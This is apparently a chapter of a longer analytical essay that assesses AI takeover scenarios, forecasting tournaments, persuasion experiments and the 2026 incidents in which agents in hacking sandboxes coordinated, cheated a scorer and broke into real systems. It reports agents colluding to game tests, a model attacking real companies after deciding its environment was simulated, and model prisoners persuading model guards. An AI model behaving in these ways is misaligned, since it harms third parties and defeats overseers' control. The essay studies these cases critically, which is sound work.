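In September 2026 the argument reached television. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned that humanity might not be here in five years. Perrigo's TIME cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), described growing alarm inside the industry. Several AI executives endorsed slowing the technology down, which intensified the debate over how plausible the scenarios are, according to the Associated Press's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), Soares insisted that this was not a science-fiction story. IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years* (2026) reported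 that Soares put the risk of extinction within a decade above 50 percent and had stopped saving for retirement.

That figure sounds milder than the title of his book, but they are compatible because the title is only about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and 60 percent sure that someone will build one within ten years, should put the risk over those years at 57 percent. Listeners who hear only the final number can't tell whether they disagree with Soares about how dangerous a superintelligence would be or about how soon it will exist.

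The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, thought that Coxon had mixed what he was in a position to know, which was what people at the two companies believed, with a speculative forecast for humanity. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained that the media rarely separate the two. He added that the constant talk of the end of the world had made it harder to deal with the harm AI was already doing.

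In October the news site Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. The companies expected one within six to twelve months and were hurrying to brief members of Congress. Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyberwar, had seen similar scenarios before. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) traced the phrase to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which a hundred million Americans watched. In the 1990s the research organisation RAND turned it into a planning method. In one RAND exercise, published in 1996, Iran crippled its neighbours and the United States with cyberattacks. During the 2026 war with Iran, Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses up to that point.

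He complains of a loop in which experts write a frightening scenario and reporters then treat "the scenario itself as evidence of threat". People worry because serious people are worried, though the scenario may have been what worried them in the first place. Each round makes the danger look better established without anyone having learned anything new about it. Something similar happened on a smaller scale when academic papers described Yudkowsky's chat games as if they were a replicated experiment.

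Lawson agreed that planning is useful and didn't dismiss every war game as mere storytelling. But he thought a company's scenarios can also work as marketing, aimed in this case at Congress. In an earlier essay, *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), he argued that stories of technological doom had helped distract the United States from Islamic extremism in the late 1990s. People who say "better safe than sorry" tend not to mention that attention to one imagined disaster leaves less for other dangers.

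He was writing about cyberattacks, not about Sable. Earlier cyber scenarios came to little, but that doesn't show that the next one will too, particularly when the attackers have new tools. His point about interests also applies to several sides of the dispute. AI companies may profit from sounding dangerous, Mechanize profits if people think the danger is imaginary, and Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who think it is real. Since almost everyone involved has an interest, it helps readers much more to know which steps of a scenario somebody has checked than to know who gains from it.

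*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) looks at how the book had aged by its first anniversary. It lists admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon and recalls that a congressman held the book up in a House chamber. It then describes AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and by July were breaking into another company's systems. Groups of these agents had coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

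These events resemble the early part of the Sable story, in which an AI escapes its company's control and starts gathering what it needs, but they don't resemble the virus or what comes after it. The authors can't easily claim credit for the resemblance. They had said that the story's details weren't predictions, so matching details can't count for much in the book's favor if wrong ones don't count against it.

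The general theory fits more of what happened. It implies that training will leave AIs with drives their makers didn't choose, and that some AIs will act on them when they get the chance. But Barnett and colleagues had listed cheating on tasks among the risks they took seriously, so the cheating that year fits their view too. The break-ins are harder to reconcile with it. They had expected a middle period in which AIs could sometimes resist control and people would notice the problems and correct them. The anniversary authors write that OpenAI didn't admit what had happened until the end of July, and that the public learned only in August that matters were much worse than the first announcements had implied.

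## 2022 to 2026: scenarios built by groups and from evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares asked readers not to treat the details of the Sable story as predictions. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, instead gave dates and figures for events, often month by month, so that anyone could later see where it had gone wrong. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI.

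In the scenario, an American company has an AI by early 2027 that programs better than any human. The company sets many copies to work on AI research, each new AI speeds up work on the next, and within a year there is a superintelligence. The story has two endings. In "Race", the company fears losing to China and continues with an AI its own staff have reason to distrust, and the AI kills humanity in 2030. In "Slowdown", the company returns to a design it can monitor, and people keep control.

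### Who checked AI 2027

Four people wrote the scenario's content, according to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in livelier prose. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, games in which people play the governments and companies in a crisis, with hundreds of participants. Hundreds of people also reviewed the text. The project's list of reviewers includes Gary Marcus, a critic of doomsday forecasts, and Carl Shulman, who had once let Yudkowsky out of the box. The forecasting group FutureSearch made its own forecasts of timelines and revenue. The project also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario.

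Yudkowsky's 2006 pathway had far less checking than this. But reviewers could only comment, and the authors decided what to keep, so Marcus's name on the list doesn't mean he found the story plausible.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander regretted that many readers had missed the research supplements, which cover computing power, timelines, the speed of the takeoff, the AI's goals and security. He thought they turned a "cool story" into a contribution backed by research. The evidence is stronger for some supplements than for others. Forecasters can extend a measured trend in computing power, but they have no past superintelligences on which to base a forecast of an AI's goals. Alexander also came away expecting AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, which seems correct given the break-ins of July 2026.

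### How the dates held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with actual events. Measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. In the scenario, an AI scores 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared with their forecast.

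Kokotajlo and his co-authors assessed their own predictions in AI 2027, using figures that others could check. They could do this only because the scenario gave dates. The results suggested that those dates were too early. By then, Kokotajlo expected AI to fully automate programming in 2029, about two years later than in the scenario.

The forecast dates soon began to move earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but wrote that their original method had "huge weaknesses". It extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AIs could complete, but it was unclear how long those tasks would have to be before an AI could replace a company's programmers.

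A much bigger revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term meant an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

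Their main evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's figures. Since October 2025, the models' combined score on a range of tests had risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. The 95 percent confidence interval for that ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the increase in speed.

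The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80 percent of that is 0.72, so on these figures AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the figure would be 1.45. METR called AI's share a guess, and the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for its view that growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. The public can't check this view, just as it couldn't check what happened in the secret AI-box games, although METR is outside the company and saw its data.

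Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had given a 1.7-fold speed-up by November a chance of less than 4 percent. The group now kept only the runs that matched the new estimate, and in those runs the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. That date therefore comes from a small share of the runs of a model that had just predicted poorly, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't say with any confidence why. Their simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, are better support for the revision.

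The test scores support the first half of AI 2027, which is about how fast AI improves. In the second half, an AI deceives its makers and, in one ending, kills everyone. That half is based mostly on arguments and games, and it doesn't follow from fast progress, because a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and still do as its makers ask.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the second half of the scenario in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the leading AI gains enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argued that if AI could transform medicine by 2029, people should also have far better ways to detect and stop a new disease. Paul Christiano had made a similar point about "AGI Ruin" in 2022. A supporter of the scenario can answer that the defences might come too late or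 depend on the AI that is plotting. Either way, whoever writes such a scenario has to decide how good the defences are, as the authors did in AI 2027.

### Letting other people choose the moves

In a tabletop exercise, the players, not the author, decide what people do. The AI Futures Project has run its own four-hour game more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players each time. The players have included researchers from the big AI companies, congressional staff and journalists. In some games, the governments do nothing and the leading company ends up with the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

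Every game starts at the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this date because it is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Because the games start there, they don't test whether AI would get that far. Most games then reach superintelligence, which isn't surprising from such a start. Every game also includes cyberattacks, but the starting situation already includes a successful one.

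Intelligence Rising is an older game from a different group. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and gained firmer rules in 2019. Players play countries such as the United States and China, and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published an analysis based on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. In these games, races between players made the world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and an unexpected crisis could completely change a game's course.

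These findings are more useful than one author's guess about what governments would do, because many people who hadn't written the story made the decisions. They also suggest that the rules don't guarantee either disaster or cooperation. But the findings are impressions from organisers, who might remember the dramatic games best, and the players knew that their mistakes would have no serious consequences.

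The organiser of such a game also has to decide whether a move works. If a player announces that their AI has copied itself to a foreign data centre, role-playing can't show whether a real AI could do that. The AI-box game had the same weakness, because the AI player supplied the results of any tests on the AI. In a tabletop exercise, the decision at least falls to an organiser who needn't want the AI to win, but the organiser is still guessing.

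RAND turned "The Day After" into a planning method in the 1990s and has since applied it to artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a series of these exercises built around a "robot insurgency". The exercises are a sensible way to find out whether officials would know whom to contact, but they can't provide evidence that robots will rebel, because they assume it from the start.

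*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, offers another defence of scenarios, one that doesn't depend on the story being likely. It suggests testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals fail this test. The test suits the plan to keep an AI in a box until its programmers are convinced that it is safe, because anyone who writes the story has to say what would convince the programmers. Someone who dislikes a policy can always write a story in which it fails, so the test works best when the policy's supporters write the story.

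### Working backwards from extinction

Another way to avoid depending on one plot is to start with the outcome, human extinction, and work out what would physically be needed to cause it. Michael Vermeer of RAND proposed a study of this kind and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. RAND published the study in 2025. Vermeer and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the sceptical hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out.

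The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and counted only outcomes in which every human being died. Even detonating all the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team still thought that engineered diseases could in principle come close to killing everyone, though the AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. It also concluded that industrial gases with a much stronger warming effect than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable if somebody secretly produced enough of them.

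Any of this would be immensely difficult. The AI would need to have human extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. Vermeer wrote that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing, but he thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

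An outsider can check much of this work. An expert on nuclear winter or epidemics can dispute RAND's figures without taking a view on superintelligence, which is roughly what Robin Hanson asked for in 2008. If all three routes had failed, the sceptics would have had a strong argument, at least about known dangers. A defender of the takeover stories would still say that a superintelligence might find a fourth route, which RAND can't rule out.

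The first of RAND's four requirements is the doubtful one. Sable kills the last survivors only as a side effect, and an AI with no use for a breathable atmosphere might ruin it as a side effect too. RAND examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would have that goal. Because the study considers only extinction, it hardly addresses a takeover that leaves people alive, for which an AI would need much less.

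### Asking the forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for probabilities instead of writing a scenario. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3 percent.

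The participants had four months to argue and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's mind, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They found this less puzzling if people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

A possible explanation was that the two sides hadn't engaged properly, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed more sharply. Rosenberg (2025) reports on this project in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Eleven "concerned" participants and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups were estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe,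 meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12, so the concerned group's median went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Even this small change was partly due to events outside the project, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed it to the attention AI was getting after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

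The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, the organisation that later became METR, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

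The two groups disagreed mostly about their starting point. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a cleverer species, such as humans, has often driven others extinct, and it put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would do severe harm at some point in the next thousand years was 30 percent, and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed, and there is now some evidence on that.

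By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across four such AI questions, the superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

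The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but this doesn't show that they were right about extinction too. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. The institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Sceptics whose low estimates for 2100 depended on slow progress in AI should raise them, but the Olympiad result isn't evidence against the view that even a very capable AI would have no reason to harm anybody.

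Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put it at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent, and both figures already look low.

Crowds generally have a good forecasting record. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved forecasts found that they matched the rate at which events occurred across 12 domains, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. These forecasts ran from hours to years ahead and people could learn from their mistakes, but nobody has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction.

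### Can many people share one picture?

None of these methods does away with the imagined part, but they differ in how much can happen that the author didn't choose.

| Method | Who supplies the assumptions | What could have come out differently | What remains imagined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Its authors, after comments from reviewers | The dates and figures | The AI's motives and the takeover |
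| Tabletop exercises | The designers and organisers | What the human players decide | What the AI can do, and whether its moves work |
| RAND's extinction report | Three researchers, using known physical limits | Whether any route to extinction survived | An AI able and willing to follow one |
| 2022 tournament | Each forecaster | The short-term answers, and whether anyone changed their mind | The events behind the estimates for 2100 |
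| Disagreement project | Two groups with opposed views | How far the groups moved | The events behind the estimates for 2100 |

An obvious objection to all of them is that a hundred people who picture the future in the same way are not much more reliable than one. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred people are as reliable as about two independent people, and adding hundreds more hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.1, they are as reliable as about nine.

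The median forecast in the tournament was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so many of the errors must have been independent. But when almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve, the median was too low as well.

Nobody has measured *r* for takeover scenarios, but there are reasons to think it is high. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, had worked at Yudkowsky's institute. The concerned group in the disagreement project came through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the work. Both groups thought that a change of mind among their peers would be one of the best reasons to change their own. A friendly review in Inference Magazine, also titled *AI 2027*, recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the AI companies' "intellectual milieu".

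People in the same milieu still disagree. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a writer at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, called "Race" the only realistic path and thought "Slowdown" contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Buterin, who knows the same literature, thought instead that the defenders had too little luck. They expect different endings but ask the same question, which is what happens once an AI far more capable than people exists.

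The sceptics have a shared picture too. Nine of the eleven in the disagreement project were superforecasters, who earned that name on questions where predicting slow change is usually right. That approach also worked in the tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, but it did not work on AI.

The best evidence against the reply comes from people who reached conclusions that their own views didn't favour. AI 2027 is a small example, because its team reported that its dates had been too early. RAND's team is a clearer one, because three sceptics looked for reasons to dismiss extinction by AI and ended up with two routes to it that they couldn't dismiss.

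## 2022 to 2026: measured persuasion and real escapes

RAND's team could look up the number of nuclear warheads, but it had to assume that an AI could get people to help it while hiding what it was doing. Researchers can now test part of that assumption because they no longer need a human to play the AI. Since 2022 they have put language models into conversation with tens of thousands of people and measured how far those people changed their minds. In 2026 AI agents also got into computer systems that nobody had meant them to reach, an unplanned test of several real boxes.

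### The engineer who believed LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing the company's language model LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to see whether it produced hateful or discriminatory text. He came to believe that it was sentient. In June 2022 he published an edited conversation in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. By then he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and had spoken to the staff of a congressional committee. Google said its reviewers had found no support for his claim. It suspended Lemoine for breaking confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

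Lemoine's case resembles the AI-box argument in that text alone won over an employee of the company that held the machine, but Lemoine hadn't resolved to resist. Early in the published conversation, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A language model tends to continue a conversation in the direction its partner sets, so LaMDA could give Lemoine the answer he expected without a plan or any insight into him. This is a slight problem for anyone designing a box, because a weak AI can win over a keeper by accident. The case is much weaker evidence of what happens when a keeper knows that the AI wants something and is on guard against it.

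Lemoine's change of mind also didn't affect how Google treated LaMDA. He mainly wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and Google didn't. In an AI-box game, the session would have ended once he was convinced, but at Google he had no authority to release the system.

### A quiz with money on it

Researchers need many conversations and a comparison group to measure how often a model persuades people and whether it does better than a human would. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online for a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during the quiz with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human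 persuaders earned money for persuading them.

Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuaders' answer 59.9 percent of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 and 35.4 percent. These figures overstate how persuasive both were, since people who took the quiz alone got about 30 percent of the questions wrong. Compared with that group, Claude's misleading arguments added about 15 wrong answers per hundred, and the humans' added about 8.

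Claude was nearly twice as good at misleading people as humans who had a financial incentive to do so. It also wrote about five times as many words per question, and Liu and colleagues found signs that part of its advantage came from making extremely confident claims. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 didn't clearly beat the human persuaders overall, but it was better at misleading people.

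Claude's lead over the humans shrank from about 13 points to about 4 by the tenth question, as its success rate fell roughly one point with each further question while the humans' stayed level. Quiz takers who remained at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6. The same experience with a human made no difference.

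The earlier calculation of how a small risk adds up over many conversations assumed that the risk stays constant, but here people became harder to persuade once they noticed a reason for distrust, and a keeper might too. However, the quiz takers could recognise a bad answer because they knew some trivia. Somebody who asks a superintelligence about molecular biology will catch far fewer of its mistakes or lies.

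The quiz otherwise differs greatly from the AI-box experiment. No participant had decided beforehand to refuse, and giving in cost a small bonus. The partner also pushed for a particular answer to a factual question, which is a much smaller request than asking to be let out.

### Conspiracy theories, in both directions

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a trial in *Science* in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and had not rebounded two months later. The result was surprising because many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little to change such believers' minds. It is the best evidence that a short text conversation with an AI can have a lasting effect on someone who starts out disagreeing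 with it.

The AI in that trial argued for the truth, but a boxed AI trying to get out might not. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested AI arguments both for and against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, from a starting average of about 55, and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory. The standard version of GPT-4o, with safeguards, did nearly as well.

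The last experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. The rise from about 12 points with GPT-4o to 23 with Claude doesn't establish a trend across models, because the instructions had changed too.

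Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief in the theories to 4.6 points. It could still mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out the context. A keeper who verified each statement, as in Armstrong's sampling method, would find no errors.

The average shift in opinion matters less for an AI box than the largest shifts, because one badly misled keeper may be enough to let the AI out. In the first experiment, 7 percent of the people who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points towards it. If each of ten keepers had a 7 percent chance of moving that far, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 percent. This calculation overstates the AI's chances, however, because it treats keepers who have resolved to refuse like people who had said they didn't know what to think.

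Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers couldn't ethically leave people with them. A second conversation corrected the model's claims straight away, and in the first experiment belief ended up nearly 6 points below its starting level. In an AI-box scenario, a correction like this, or second thoughts like SoundLogic's, would help only if it came before the keeper let the AI out.

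The fourth experiment also measured people's willingness to act separately from their beliefs. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Claude, the model that raised belief the most, raised the share of people willing to post in favour of a theory by only about 9 percentage points, a difference that could just about be due to chance. People apparently hesitate to publicly endorse something they have only just come to believe. A gatekeeper might hesitate for the same reason, because colleagues would know who opened the box.

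People who trusted AI more were easier to sway in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to sway. It isn't clear what this implies for the staff of an AI company, who use AI all day and may also trust it.

### Voters

The largest of these trials, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, tested how well 19 language models could change the views of 76,977 British participants on 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale on average, and by about 26 points if they had initially disagreed. It worked by filling the conversation with factual claims, nearly 30 percent of which were inaccurate. A typical conversation lasted about nine minutes, and between 36 and 42 percent of the change remained a month later.

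Extra training for persuasion and instructions to supply a lot of information each made a bigger difference than tailoring the argument to the individual, which added less than a point. This is hard to reconcile with the hours Tuxedage spent researching SoundLogic, and with an earlier trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did better in debates when it knew its opponent's age, politics and other details. Perhaps detailed knowledge of a person's values helps much more than a few demographic facts, but neither trial gave the model anything like that knowledge.

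Hause Lin and colleagues published related experiments in *Nature* the same month, on people who had more or less decided how to vote. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposing voters was about 10 points. It seems reasonable to think that Americans were harder to move because they had been hearing about both candidates for years.

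The smaller effects found among American voters are probably the better guide to how a gatekeeper would respond, because someone who has resolved to keep the box shut is more like a committed voter than like someone unsure about the moon landings. But those voters hadn't set out to resist persuasion, and they talked for minutes, whereas Yudkowsky's first gatekeepers had agreed to at least two hours. A closer test of the AI-box scenario would pay people well to hold out, tell them beforehand what the model will try to persuade them to do, and let the conversation run for several hours.

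The models in all these trials were also far from superintelligent, so a success is more informative than a failure, as with the human games. In the successes so far, people only changed their answers on a scale, and they gave up almost nothing by doing so.

### A model prisoner and a model guard

One experiment did give the listener a duty to refuse, but the listener was a language model. In *I Want to Break Free!*, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) had language models play a prisoner and a guard in a setup inspired by the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. The guard's goal was to keep order. The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape, and had nine messages to persuade the guard. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five models, then set aside two models because they kept confusing the roles.

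Asking for yard time worked in 65 percent of conversations with the model Llama 3, 50.5 percent with Command R and 23 percent with Orca 2. Escapes were rare, at 3.4 percent for Llama 3 and 5 percent for Command R. Orca 2 had 8 escapes in 200 runs, which the paper gives as 6.5 percent, probably because it excludes the runs that broke down.

The low escape rates are misleading, because the prisoner usually didn't try to escape. With Llama 3, it made no attempt to talk its way out in 91 percent of cases, although its assigned goal was to escape. If 9 percent of the prisoners tried and 3.4 percent got out, more than a third of the attempts succeeded. The same calculation gives about 16 percent for Command R and 12 percent for Orca 2. These rates are rough because there were very few escapes, but the guards don't look very reliable.

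Both sides were small models from 2024 acting out a scene, and a guard that grants an escape in a story has not let anything out. The result matters mainly because one AI system now often watches another. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the internet. Software picked out 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude reviewed them. No human staff could read that much. People who worry about talking to a boxed superintelligence will have to ask how easily it could talk to its machine guards.

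### The developers open the box

In the 2002 proposal, the programmers were to test the AI before releasing it. Commercial developers offered their models to the public and began connecting them to the internet within months. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could visit websites, fill in forms and run programs for their users.

Developers removed most of the restrictions that made up the box without any model having to argue for it. Customers wanted help with email and code, and rival companies were offering it, which is the competitive pressure Vinge had predicted in 1993. This help was a much smaller benefit than the cure for cancer that the AI in Yudkowsky's game can offer. Developers removed the restrictions because the models seemed useful and fairly harmless, which was mostly true of the models of 2023.

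Developers still use boxes when testing AI models. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has it attack imitation targets inside an isolated environment called a sandbox, usually with the filters against misuse switched off. These sandboxes are the nearest real equivalents of the sealed hardware imagined in 2002, and in 2026 several of them failed to contain the models being tested.

The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for people to download. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.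 They spent six days at OpenAI, and two of the three work for METR, the organisation that later examined Anthropic's rate of progress.

The agents were trying to get a passing mark, not to be free. Many had tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. Within hours they had worked out what the correct answers would look like, but they expected the automated scorer to also check how each agent had obtained its answer. The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of efforts to understand the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

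*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. Some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares had asked why anyone should expect AIs to act together. These agents did so within a day of discovering each other, although they had an obvious reason to, since they were working for marks on similar tasks.

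Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests that everyone involved believed were isolated. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

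This is almost the reverse of the AI-box game, in which the AI knows that it is confined and wants to leave. Claude had been told that it was confined when it wasn't, and treated real companies as part of a simulation. In one case, the model Mythos 5 noted that if the internet was real, its next step would be a real attack. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that it went ahead after deciding that the environment was simulated, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026. Anthropic used the term "biased reasoning" for Claude's tendency to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also faulted Claude for recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task.

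In this case a model behaved badly because it thought it was in a test, whereas Chalmers had worried that an AI might behave well because it knew it was being watched in one. Either effect makes a test a poor guide to what the model would do outside it, and a keeper can't correct for the effect without knowing which one is present.

The third case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge in late July. In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 attempts (about 21 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The attempts weren't independent, though, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that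 later agents found and used.

None of the agents in the AISI case tried to escape from the institute's systems. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, as it normally did for such tests. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" with the network open and the filters off. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because until then it had not been clear that well-trained models needed this instruction.

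The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the industry's problem is badly controlled environments in which companies remove restrictions on their models, rather than models escaping. That fairly describes what happened at Anthropic and AISI, but not the case of OpenAI's agents, which did get past the barriers around them.

### Did the agents fool anybody?

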